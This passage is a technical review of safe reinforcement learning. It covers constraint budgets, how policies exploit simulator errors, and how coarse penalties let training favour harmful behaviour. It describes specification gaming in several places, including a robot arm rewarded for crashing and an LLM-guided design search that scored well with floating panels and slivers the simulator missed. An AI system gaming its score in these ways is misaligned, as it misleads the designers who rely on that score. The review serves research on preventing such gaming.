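CPO had more clean episodes on some of the harder tasks but accomplished little. On Point Goal, for example, 86% of its episodes were clean, but its average reward was −1.5. SB-TRPO is a better compromise, though it is still far from zero violations on the Push and Goal tasks. Wagner and colleagues suggest that rare cost signals and noisy gradients are part of the cause, and they recommend extra safeguards when the policy is in use. Their method is also not designed to prevent violations during training, which they assume happens in a simulator or another controlled setting.

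### Faster recovery after a violation

CSPO (Belouadah et al., 2026) keeps the ordinary multiplier and a positive budget but adds a correction whenever the policy exceeds the budget. The correction is weaker when a small change in the network's parameters would reduce the cost a lot, because a strong correction would overshoot, and stronger when the cost barely responds.

Let g be the amount by which the cost exceeds the budget, and let ‖∇g‖ be the steepness of the cost as the network's parameters change. If the cost changed in a straight line, the shortest step back to the budget would have length g/‖∇g‖. CSPO aims for a fraction α of that step by using an effective multiplier of

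λ + αg/‖∇g‖²

when g is positive, and λ alone otherwise. For a ledge robot with q = 1, the excess is 0.005 and the steepness is 0.01, so the correction adds 50α to the multiplier. Multiplying this by the steepness gives a change in q of 0.5α. With α = 1 and a learning rate of 1, the correction alone would therefore bring q from 1 to 0.5, exactly on budget.

The correction resembles Stooke and colleagues' proportional term, except that its strength adjusts to the steepness and it is zero for any policy within the budget. It therefore doesn't change which policies solve the constrained problem. The correction comes from a squared penalty on the excess. That penalty alone would leave the policy slightly over budget, but in CSPO the multiplier removes the remaining excess.

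Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, training each method five times. They measured recovery time as the number of 20,000-step epochs from the first epoch over the limit until the average cost was back within it. On the PointGoal navigation task, CSPO recovered in 3.1 epochs on average, compared with 7.1 for an ordinary Lagrangian method, and earned slightly more reward (23.8 compared with 21.8). On a task where a simulated four-legged robot had a speed limit, CSPO recovered in 5.2 epochs, compared with 14.0 for the Lagrangian method.

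Other methods did better than CSPO on some tasks. On the HalfCheetah running task, CSPO earned 2,008, while a PID multiplier earned 2,798 and also stayed within the budget. A method that combines a multiplier with an ordinary squared penalty recovered faster than CSPO on three of the nine tasks. CSPO also needs a good estimate of the cost gradient, which is hard to get when violations are rare. The designer still has to choose α, which was 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion in the main results. An automatic rule for setting α gave similar costs but did not consistently earn more than a well-chosen fixed value.

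### What a budget on the average permits

CSPO's recovery times measure only how quickly the average cost returns to its budget. A policy can meet a budget of 25 even if three episodes in every 100 have 800 unsafe steps each, as long as the other 97 have none.

SB-TRPO's results on Point Goal have a similar pattern. The average cost of 18 would meet the usual budget of 25, but about a third of episodes contained a violation, and those episodes must have averaged about 56.

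*Saute RL* reports the spread directly, for a simulated car that had to reach a goal among hazards. These are costs per episode during training:

| Method | Average | 90% of episodes at or below | 99% of episodes at or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| PID multiplier | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté RL | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The PID multiplier reduced the average cost by almost a third, but the 99th percentile of episode cost was higher than without any constraint. The multiplier responded only to the average, so it did nothing to prevent this increase.

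Sauté RL aims to keep every episode within its safety budget. It adds the amount of budget already used to the state, so the policy can take a risk early in an episode and stop taking risks when the budget runs out. A budget that applies only to the average across episodes doesn't require the policy to stop, even when an episode is going very badly.

Budgets "per step" can be misleading too. *TRC* (2023) writes CPO's budget as d/(1 − γ), the discounted total for an agent that incurs a cost of d at every step. With d = 0.025 and γ = 0.99, the total is 2.5. A d of 0.025 seems to allow only 25 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode. However, a policy that is safe for the first 370 steps and unsafe for the remaining 630 also meets the budget, because discounting gives later violations very little weight. Stooke and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling the undiscounted cost of each episode,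 which is possible when episodes have a fixed length.

A limit that must hold at each step allows none of this. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims to satisfy such a limit with high probability, again using a trust region and a recovery step that only reduces the violation. It checks each update against estimates from sampled episodes, so approximation errors can still affect whether the limit holds.

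### The ledge under a budget

With the limit set at d = 0.005, the best policy in the simulator takes the ledge half the time. It earns 8 on average and falls in 0.5% of simulated episodes. With the real ledge, it falls in 5% of episodes, ten times the limit.

| Method | Chance of taking the ledge | Average return | Simulated fall rate | Real fall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 100, simulator | 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
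| Fixed penalty of 500, simulator | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget of 0.005, simulator | 0.5 | 8 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Budget of 0.005, real falls | 0.05 | 6.2 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |

The multiplier that matches the simulated budget is 400. If the algorithm could count real falls, the multiplier would be 40, and the robot would take the ledge one time in twenty. Relying on the simulator therefore makes both the penalty per fall and the number of real falls ten times as high, so a high multiplier is not evidence that a policy is cautious.

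A fixed penalty of 500 happens to be safer than the budget here, because it rules out the ledge altogether. The constrained policy uses its whole budget in the simulator, which underestimates the risk of a fall tenfold, so its real risk is ten times the budget. PID control would reach the same policy with less oscillation, and CSPO would return to it faster after a violation, but both adjust the penalty for a fall using falls counted in the simulator. SB-TRPO, with its budget of zero, would learn to take the long route because the simulator shows some risk on the ledge, but would take the ledge every time if the simulator showed none.

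## Why do policies exploit a simulator's errors?

Training in a simulator selects policies with high simulated return, whether they are good or the simulator overestimates their return. Suppose 100 policies all earn the same real return, and the simulator's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The policy with the highest simulated return will look about 2.5 better than it is, on average. A more thorough search increases this expected overestimate, to about 3.9 with 10,000 policies.

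The ledge robot's simulator has one error, and whether it does harm depends on the penalty. With a penalty of λ per fall, always taking the ledge scores 10 − 0.01λ in the simulator and 10 − 0.10λ in reality. The long route scores 6 in both.

| Penalty per fall | Ledge, simulated score | Ledge, real score | Long route | Route after training | Best real route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.8 | 8 | 6 | Ledge | Ledge |
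| 100 | 9 | 0 | 6 | Ledge | Long |
| 500 | 5 | −40 | 6 | Long | Long |

The critical penalty, as before, is 40 in reality and 400 in the simulator. If a designer sets the penalty at 100, more than double what real falls require, the robot still takes the ledge on every trip and, in reality, falls on one in ten. The expected penalty per trip is 1 point in the simulator and 10 in reality.

An error in the other direction would be less dangerous. If the chance of a fall were 0.5 in the simulator, a robot with a penalty of 20 would take the long route, scoring 6 instead of 8 but never falling.

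*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the problem to evolutionary robotics in the 1990s. Researchers bred robot controllers in simulation by keeping and varying the best performers, and the controllers came to depend on differences between simulated and real physics. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey wrote about this "reality gap" in 1995. The phrase "model exploitation" became established after Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 work on training policies inside learned world models.

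### Simulators that leave out failure

Hand-built simulators often have exploitable errors where objects touch. Aljalbout and colleagues note that inaccurate contact models can produce spurious internal forces and unrealistic motion. A learned simulator is most likely to be wrong where it had little data, and its training data may contain no failures.

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured a case much like the ledge. Singh rebuilt a published learned simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, using 200 seconds of recorded walking in which the robot never fell. Singh then trained policies in three of the rebuilt simulators and ran them in a separate physics model of the robot. The policies fell in at most 0.2% of episodes in the learned simulators, but in all 80 episodes in the physics model.

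The part of the simulator that predicts falls had no examples to learn from. Even when Singh supplied the robot's true recent movements, the simulators predicted only 0 to 12% of falls that were less than 0.2 seconds away. Training had also taken the policies' simulated states and commands far from the recorded data, 6.6 to 7.9 times as far as those of the original developers' policy.

The simulated returns didn't indicate that the policies would fail. The three failing policies earned between 3.79 and 5.13 in their own simulators. A policy trained in the developers' released simulator earned only 2.07 there, but it fell in 10% of its physics episodes. The study covers one robot with one gait. Its physics model is also a simulator, which Singh built by hand, so the results don't show how the policies would perform on hardware.

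Learned video simulators for robot arms can also overstate a policy's success. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared the success rates predicted by such simulators with results from a physics simulator, across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The baseline models generated successful endings for failed grasps, so they overstated success most for policies that often failed. On the line fitted to their predictions, a true success rate of 10% corresponds to a predicted rate of about 18%. A policy trained on such episodes would receive reward for failed grasps.

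### When a reversed ranking is unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation as a disagreement about which of two policies is better. The real and simulated transition models are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ with

R(π) > R(π′) and R̂(π′) > R̂(π).

The reward here includes any penalty. In the ledge example with a penalty of 100, π takes the long route and π′ takes the ledge. The definition has the same form as an earlier one for reward hacking, where the reward or penalty is wrong instead of the transitions.

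Two models can avoid a reversal in two ways: they can be equivalent, meaning they rank every pair of policies the same way, or one can be trivial, meaning every policy earns the same return under it. In the ledge example, the models are equivalent for penalties below 40 or above 400, and the real model is trivial at exactly 40. Between 40 and 400, they rank any two policies in opposite order if those policies take the ledge with different probabilities.

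The paper proves that these are the only exceptions if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that it includes at least one policy together with all policies whose action probabilities are slightly different. The set of all policies that choose actions at random, with fixed probabilities in each state, meets this condition.

The proof treats a policy as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. The gradient of the return at that point is the direction in which the return rises fastest. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities. Raising the first by one small unit increases the real return by 1 and the simulated return by 0.98. Raising the second by one unit increases the simulated return by 0.2 but doesn't affect the real return. The two gradients are only about 12 degrees apart. Yet lowering the first probability by one unit and raising the second by six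 increases the simulated return by 0.22 and reduces the real return by 1. A change like this exists whenever the gradients don't point in exactly the same direction.

The harder case is when the gradients line up at every policy in a small region. In a finite MDP, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so gradients that line up throughout a small region must line up everywhere. The proof then connects any two policies with the same real return by a path along which the real return stays constant. Because the gradients line up, the simulated return also stays constant along this path. The simulated return therefore depends only on the real return and rises with it, so the models are equivalent.

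The theorem covers only MDPs with finitely many states and actions, while a robot's position and speed vary continuously. It also does not establish how large the reversal is, and it may be tiny. Reversals exist even among policies within any fixed margin of the best return, but if that margin is small in reality, choosing the wrong policy loses little return.

The theorem also doesn't imply that training will move from a better policy to a worse one. In the example with two probabilities, following the simulated gradient still raises the real return, because the simulated and real gradients point in nearly the same direction. Training reduces the real return when the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart. This can happen late in training, once the policy has made the improvements that raise both returns and the remaining simulated gains come from the simulator's errors.

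A simulator can also rank policies correctly and still be too inaccurate to enforce a budget, because a budget limits the size of the cost. The ledge simulator ranks policies correctly by fall rate, but the policy trained under a budget of 0.005 falls ten times as often as the budget allows.

### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter, so the paper adds a tolerance ε. A reversal now counts only if the real return favours one policy by more than ε and the simulated return favours the other by more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that no such reversal exists as long as

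1/(1 − γ) ≤ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent, which is 100 at γ = 0.99. The right side is the safe horizon. The model error δ is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event at the next step. δ is the value of this distance at the state and action where the models differ most.

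With a tolerance of 1 and an error of 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20 and the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. This corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. Other errors give:

| Model error δ | Safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 | Matching discount factor | Largest possible reversal at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 steps | 0.76 | 90.8 |
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 0.91 | 49.7 |
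| 0.001 | 32.6 steps | 0.97 | 9.0 |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model a hundred times as accurate. A reversal counts only if it exceeds the tolerance in both models, so the guarantee still allows a policy that looks slightly better in the simulator to be up to 2ε worse in reality.

The paper uses an example to show that the bound is tight. We can picture it as a robot with two gaits that earns 1 per step while it is upright and nothing after a fall. In reality, the first gait is safe and the second causes a fall with probability 0.01 per step. In the simulator, the second gait is safe and the first causes falls with that probability. The simulator's predictions are off by at most one percentage point, but a fall cancels all later rewards. At γ = 0.99, the first gait has a discounted return of 100 in reality and the second about 50,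 but a policy trained in the simulator uses the second.

Errors compound because each one can change the reward at later steps. Over a horizon of h steps, an agent has about h chances to meet an error, each with probability δ, and each error can affect the reward for up to h steps. The total effect is therefore roughly δh² while the errors are small. It stays below ε when h is below √(ε/δ), which is the paper's simplified formula. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 10 steps.

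Errors in learned simulators also often compound, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. Singh measured this effect by deleting the smallest 30% of the weights in rebuilt simulators. One step ahead, the pruned simulators kept 90% of their advantage over a forecast that nothing would change. After 100 steps they kept 39%, and after 368 steps they were worse than that forecast.

The safe horizon is often too pessimistic, since a single badly modelled state sets δ even if no sensible policy visits it. In two small examples in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* with γ = 0.9, the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula's upper limits were 8.79 and 8.52. The safe horizon is even less informative for a simulator that predicts one exact position. If that position is off by any amount, the total variation distance is 1, and the safe horizon shrinks to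 1 + ε.

Planning over a short horizon can work well. The method in *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans a short way ahead in a learned model and replans at every step. Its predicted and actual returns differed little on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, which the paper suggests is due to the short horizon and the replanning.

However, shortening the horizon also weakens the penalty for later failures. At γ = 0.91, a fall 50 steps away counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one.

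### Training the simulator where the policy will use it

Fitting a learned simulator usually means minimising its average one-step error on recorded data, but Singh found that low error can be a poor guide to whether the simulator will produce a working policy. Singh adjusted the developers' released simulator using data from the physics model and tested 18 of the resulting versions. All 18 predicted the physics model better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk. A more useful check was to run the developers' own policy, which was known to walk, inside each version and see how well it followed its commands.

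Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose judging a simulator by the policy whose return it gets most wrong. Their aim is to choose the transition model P̂ that solves

minimise over P̂ the maximum over π of |R(π) − R̂(π)|.

Searching for that policy directly is resource-intensive, so the method trains a policy to look for prediction errors instead. This policy acts in the real environment, and its reward at each step is the size of the simulator's error. The method measures this error by the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far the predicted next states are from the real ones, so a slightly misplaced position counts as a small error. The simulator then trains on the data this policy collects, and the process repeats.

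Dann and colleagues prove that the largest gap between real and simulated return is at most γL times the highest total error that any policy can accumulate, where L is the steepest rate at which the simulated future return changes with the state. This is only an upper bound, so a policy may find large prediction errors that hardly affect the return, such as errors about a part of the scene irrelevant to the task.

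In one example of the method, an agent has to pass through a gap in a wall while a strong wind pushes it downwards. Random movement at the start of training produced too little data near the gap, so the simulator predicted the wind wrongly. The method then concentrated its sampling near the gap, and the final simulator predicted the wind accurately.

They also tested the method on five simulated control tasks, using an initial data set designed to under-represent difficult situations, such as contact with the ground. The method reduced the prediction error in those situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum task, the error in difficult situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The comparison favors the method because the standard simulator was trained only on the initial data.

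A further experiment compared the two methods more evenly, giving each a million steps in the target environment. The standard method collected its data with a policy that sought reward. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each learned simulator. Policies trained in their simulator came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those trained in the standard simulator failed on three. The target environments were physics simulations, so neither experiment tested transfer to hardware.

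Looking for a simulator's errors on a real robot could be dangerous, because the robot may have to fall to reveal them. In fifty trips along the ledge, it would fall about five times, while the simulator predicts an average of 0.5 falls. That difference would be good evidence that the simulator is wrong.

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collect the extra data with the policy they are training. They work with robot arms that follow written instructions, and their simulator generates video of what the arm will do. As the policy changes, it takes actions that are rare in the simulator's training data, and the simulator can then show a grasp succeeding when it would fail on the real robot. They therefore fit the simulator to 1,500 episodes from the initial policy, improve the policy inside it, and refit the simulator with 1,000 episodes from the improved policy. They also start some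 simulated episodes close to the decisive moment of a task, so that fewer errors build up before that moment.

Average success on simulated tasks rose from 40.5% to 69.5%, compared with 50.9% for an earlier method that used the same number of episodes but fitted its simulator only once. On a real Franka arm, success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, compared with 64.5% for the earlier method. Jiang and colleagues also used a better video model, so refitting accounts for only part of the difference.

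Another approach repairs the simulator without collecting new real data. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people pairs of simulated episodes and asking which is more physically realistic. It asks about realism rather than success because people judging success might choose an episode where the agent reaches its goal by passing through a wall. The method draws its questions mainly from states where several copies of the model disagree. Other methods leave the simulator unchanged and penalise the policy for entering such states.

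In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%. Spreading the same number of comparisons evenly over the maze raised it to 93.2%. A program that knew the true dynamics stood in for the human judges. The experiment measured prediction accuracy but did not test whether policies trained in the repaired simulator did better in the real maze.

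## How do coarse penalties leave openings?

A policy can do harm even if its simulator predicts every movement correctly, because the designer also has to decide what counts as a violation and how heavily to penalize each one. A penalty is coarse if it is the same size for violations that do different amounts of harm, or if it is zero for some of them.

The simplest coarse penalty depends only on whether a failure occurs. In the ledge example, a fall from any height gets a penalty of 1. Suppose the robot can choose between a ledge 20 cm above the ground with a reward of 9 and one 3 m above the ground with a reward of 10, and is equally likely to fall from either. No penalty weight can make the low ledge the better choice, because the high one always scores one point more.

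Penalties like this are common. In *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tasks for testing safe-learning methods, a robot incurs the same cost for each step over the speed limit, whether it is going 1% too fast or at double the limit. Touching the ground with a restricted limb and leaving the permitted area also incur fixed costs. Other costs in the benchmark are graded, such as the cost of rising above a height limit, which grows with the excess. In automated driving, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a fixed penalty for any collision as the simplest way to encourage safety and cites a dozen papers that use one.

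A designer can also leave a harm out of the reward altogether. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reward that counts a car's progress but ignores its passengers' comfort, so harsh acceleration isn't penalized.

When several costs share one budget, a policy can reduce one and increase another. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, combines costs for excessive motion, contact between the hands, motor power and risk to particular joints into one weighted sum with one budget. If the budget is 25, a policy might use 15 on motion and 10 on contact. If it learns to move more smoothly and uses only 5 on motion, it can double its contact cost to 20 and stay within budget. This trade is acceptable only if the weights reflect the actual harm from each source.

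Penalties can also miss what happens between checks. For example, a robot arm might have to keep out of a strip 5 cm wide, with the simulator checking its position every 0.05 seconds and applying a penalty of 1 each time it finds the arm inside. An arm moving at v metres per second covers 0.05v metres between checks, so on average 1/v checks find it in the strip. The average penalty for a crossing is 2 at 0.5 m/s but only 0.5 at 2 m/s. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the arm cross faster, even though it has 16 times the kinetic energy at the higher speed.

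Most limits have a threshold and carry no penalty below it. If a robot may move at up to 1 m/s near people, it incurs no penalty at 0.99 m/s, however close the people are.

### When a collision costs less than light contact

A penalty that counts the time steps of a violation doesn't measure its force. Suppose a robot arm gets a reward of 20 for carrying a part past a fixture and a penalty of 1 for each time step it touches the fixture. It can swing past quickly and hit the fixture for one step, doing 50 units of damage, or slide past slowly in light contact for five steps, doing 5 units of damage in total.

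| Movement | Damage | Measured cost | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast swing with a collision | 50 | 1 | 19 | 10 |
| Slow slide with light contact | 5 | 5 | 15 | −30 |

Training therefore leads to the collision, and a larger penalty increases the collision's advantage, which is 4λ. Even if sliding earned 3 points more before penalties, the collision would score higher at any λ above 0.75. A designer who raised the penalty to stop the arm from rubbing against the fixture could instead train it to crash.

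A constraint has the same fault. A budget of 1 allows the arm to collide in every episode but not to slide past in every episode. If the arm keeps sliding past, a Lagrange multiplier that starts at zero rises and pushes the policy towards colliding. Setting the penalty above the threshold that guarantees safety doesn't help either, because the guarantee covers only the failures that the designer has defined.

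### Changes that a penalty does not oppose

Gradients show why this problem is general. Training makes many small changes to the parameters of the policy's neural network. If v is one such change, the penalised score changes by approximately

v·∇R̂ − λ v·∇Ĉ,

where ∇R̂ and ∇Ĉ are the gradients of the simulated return and the measured cost. If v·∇Ĉ is zero, the measured cost stays flat and λ has no effect on whether the change raises the score. The change may still do a great deal of harm in reality.

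Suppose the arm has only two parameters, the duration of contact and its force. Raising either by one unit adds 1 to the return, but the penalty subtracts λ for each unit of duration and nothing for force. The gradient of the penalised score is then (1 − λ, 1). At λ = 3 it is (−2, 1), so training makes the contact shorter and harder. A larger λ shortens the contact faster but leaves the second component at 1, so the force keeps increasing.

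A real policy has far more parameters. In a network with a million of them, the changes that leave one cost unchanged to first order form a space of 999,999 dimensions. Most of those changes are harmless, since they hardly affect the robot's behaviour or they reduce its reward. Whether a harmful one exists depends on what remains of the gradients of simulated return and real harm after removing the part of each that lies along the gradient of the measured cost. If both remainders are nonzero and don't point in exactly opposite directions, some change raises simulated return and real harm without changing the measured cost. Following the remaining return gradient increases the harm if the angle between the remainders is less than 90 degrees.

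The argument resembles the exploitability theorem, but it compares measured cost with real harm rather than two returns, and it applies even when the simulator's transitions are perfect. Each added cost removes at most one dimension, so a hundred costs would still leave at least 999,900 dimensions. Separate costs help only if they measure the harms that reward-seeking changes are likely to cause.

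When a penalty applies only above a limit, the cost gradient is zero everywhere below it, so the penalty has no effect on small changes there, including those that bring the policy closer to the limit.

### Settling at the edge of a limit

In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, a simulated cart had to explore as many different states as possible, which included swinging a hinged pole upright. The cost was zero within 2 units of the centre of the track and equal to the excess distance beyond that. Swinging the pole up faster takes more room, and late in training the policy learned to use the track almost up to the limit.

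This mostly worked in the simulator. About 94% of the policies saved over the last 500 rounds of training had a constraint value of 0.01 or less. The cost was also graded, so the penalty was not especially coarse. The danger comes from using the policy outside the simulator. If a real cart travelled 0.05 units further than the simulated one on each swing, a policy that stopped just short of the limit in simulation would cross it every time.

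Budgets on average cost can have a similar effect. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained a simulated car to reach goals among hazards with a cost budget of 25. One version limited the average cost, while the other limited the part of each episode's cost above the budget, so a low-cost episode could not offset a high-cost one.

| What the constraint limits | Average return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
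|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36% | 46.0 |
| Excess in each episode | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% | 31.4 |

The second version's return was only about 2% lower. Both versions tracked the cost so far in each episode, so tracking it was not enough to keep the first version away from its budget.

One way to smooth the multiplier's response keeps the penalty at zero until the average cost passes the budget, so the penalty can react late if the cost estimates are out of date. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a multiplier that uses the costs of current trajectories and can rise while the policy is still within budget.

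### Solar panels that floated

Coarse scoring also affects searches that don't use reinforcement learning. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) looked for arrangements of solar panels that would collect more energy than a flat panel. A large language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generated the arrangement, and a simulator scored each resulting arrangement by the energy it would collect on a June day in Boston.

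The first designs were about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in the air. Light could pass beneath these panels, and the score did not penalize missing support. Brenner and colleagues added a check that starts from the panels touching the ground and moves to any panel that shares a corner with one already reached. A design receives a large penalty if the check misses any panel.

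The next search exploited the way the simulator traced light by producing slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of panels with tiny gaps between them. The simulator checked for obstacles at discrete intervals and missed some of these panels. The missed panels cast no shadow, so several panels could collect the same light. The searches also placed panels outside the permitted area, where they could avoid shadows. Brenner and colleagues added penalties for overlapping panels and enforced the boundary.

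After each search, a coding agent and a human expert checked the best designs for violations of physics, the agent patched the simulator or the score, and the search started again. With the patches in place, the best design collected about 2.3 times as much energy as a flat panel. It beat an open cube, a human design from 2012 with the same panel area, by 2.9%.

The language model did not follow a gradient, but the selection had the same effect as in the argument above. Floating panels raised the score without increasing any measured violation. Each patch then closed an opening that someone had noticed. A robot that presses slightly too hard is more difficult to spot in a picture than a floating panel. The final scores also come from the patched simulator, so a remaining error of a few per cent could explain the advantage over the cube.

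### Charging for severity

The most direct remedy is to make the penalty grow with the harm. In the arm example, a penalty of 1 per unit of damage comes to 50 for the collision and 5 for the slide, so sliding becomes the better choice. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, some driving rewards already vary the collision penalty with the type of road user hit, the damage or the speed of the impact.

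*Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) sets the reward for a collision at −1000(v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed in metres per second. The penalty is 500 when the car is at a standstill and 36,500 at its maximum speed of 6 m/s. Because of these large differences, the future return changes drastically near a collision, which makes it harder for a neural network to predict. The paper therefore splits the prediction into one part for collisions and one for efficiency and smoothness, learns them separately and combines them.

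A more finely graded penalty doesn't always reduce violations. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains robots that act on camera images and written instructions, and uses a learned critic to control when safety overrides the task. It compares a yes-or-no collision signal with a graded one, in which another AI model scores severity against a written rubric, while keeping the rest of the method the same.

| Task | Success, yes-or-no | Success, graded | Safety cost, yes-or-no | Safety cost, graded |
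|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot navigation | 31% | 54% | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 65% | 68% | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES fetching | 60% | 49% | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Franka arm reaching | 25% | 45% | 1.20 | 3.50 |

The graded signal raised success on three of the four tasks but reduced the safety cost on only two. According to the paper, the yes-or-no signal did not indicate how close a collision was, so the override came on too early and kept the robot from working in safe areas. With the graded signal, the TurtleBot and the Franka arm completed their tasks more often, but their safety cost more than doubled.

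### Separate budgets and margins

To keep a low cost under one limit from offsetting a high cost under another, each limit can have its own budget and multiplier. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tried this with a simulated car that incurs costs for entering hazard zones, touching vases and setting vases in motion. With a budget of 15 for each cost, the car earned a reward of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45. With a single budget of 25 for the combined cost, it earned 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2. Separate budgets did better on both measures, though the comparison isn't exact because the budgets differ in size.

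The separate budgets also gave the designer more control. With both budgets at zero, the hazard cost was 2.66 and the cost of moving vases was 1.67. Raising only the hazard budget to 25 increased the hazard cost to 5.89, while the vase cost stayed close to its earlier level, at 1.52. With a single combined budget, the car could have used the increase for either hazards or vases.

Another option is to rank the costs. *LexiSafe* (2026), a method for learning from recorded data, can reduce the costs in order of priority before it improves the reward. For example, a designer might rank avoiding collisions above obeying traffic rules, without having to say how many traffic offences are as bad as a collision. However, the paper's analysis suggests that each additional cost can increase the data needed.

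Margins deal with gaps between checks. At speeds of up to 2 m/s, the arm from the earlier example can travel 10 cm between checks. If the penalty also covers the 10 cm on either side of the forbidden strip, a check will find the arm in this margin before it reaches the strip. *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more general result for drones whose policy chooses targets at intervals while a faster controller follows those targets. The original limits hold at all times if the policy satisfies suitably tightened limits, the controller's tracking error has a known bound, and the limits don't change too abruptly as the drone moves.

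An alternative is to check more often. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the dynamics are smooth enough and the control rate is fast enough, meeting suitable conditions at each check implies safety between checks. The guarantee in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) assumes continuous control, but its controller acts in steps, and each step can briefly break a limit. The resulting errors shrink as the time step does. These errors and other approximations, such as considering only each agent's nearest neighbours, account for violation rates below 2% in the paper's tests.

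A margin can also protect a policy that settles at the edge of a limit. Moving the cart's threshold from 2 units to 1.8 would allow for an error of 0.2 units. The designer still needs to know how large the errors can be, and a margin based on a simulator that understates the arm's top speed would be too narrow.

### Sparse and dense penalties

A sparse penalty is zero until a violation occurs, while a dense one gives the agent some signal at most steps. In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2019), Quint, Xu and colleagues use dense costs to reduce the excessive caution that large sparse penalties can cause early in training.

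They track each rule with a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states as the episode unfolds. For a rule against collisions, the states can represent distance to the nearest hazard. Each state q has a potential

Φ(q) = (1/2)^(t/t₀),

where t is the expected number of steps until the next violation and t₀ is a baseline, the length of an episode divided by the number of violations allowed. For an episode of 1,000 steps with a limit of 25, t₀ is 40. The potential is 0.84 when a violation is 10 steps away on average, 0.5 at 40 steps and 0.03 at 200.

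A move from state q to state q′ adds β(γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)) to the cost, where β sets the strength of the signal. Approaching a violation therefore raises the cost, and backing away lowers it. Over an episode, the discounted added terms cancel except for the potentials at the start and end. This form is meant to speed up learning without changing which policy is best, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking of policies. In the arm example, the collision would remain the better choice.

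The dense cost helped only in some settings. In Safety Gym, it improved the return at a given level of cost only when the penalty weight was small. Quint and colleagues also tested eight pairings of an Atari game with a rule, such as a ban on rapid back-and-forth movements. The dense cost gave the fewest violations in three of the eight pairings and the highest reward in three.

Giving the policy the automaton's state as an extra input helped more consistently, reducing the rate at which costs built up during training on 11 of 12 Safety Gym tasks. Knowing how close a violation is may therefore help the agent more than being penalized before it happens.

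### More numbers to get wrong

The drawback of finer penalties is that each added penalty needs a weight, and designers often choose weights badly. Knox and colleagues examined published reward functions for automated driving. They compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine functions they could evaluate scored the crash higher. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error.

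Tests in *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark based on a video game, confirmed that even a single penalty weight is hard to set. Penalties can also interact. Knox and colleagues point out that separate penalties for collisions and repair costs penalize a dented bumper twice. In a grid world from *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, when the cost of falling into a hole was reduced from 50 to 2, the overall penalty weight had to rise to give similar results.

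Coarse penalties still involve these choices. A penalty that counts steps of contact penalizes a violent step as much as a gentle one, and one that leaves out a harm gives it zero weight. With separate budgets, the designer can at least state each limit in its own units, without deciding how much speeding is as bad as one collision.

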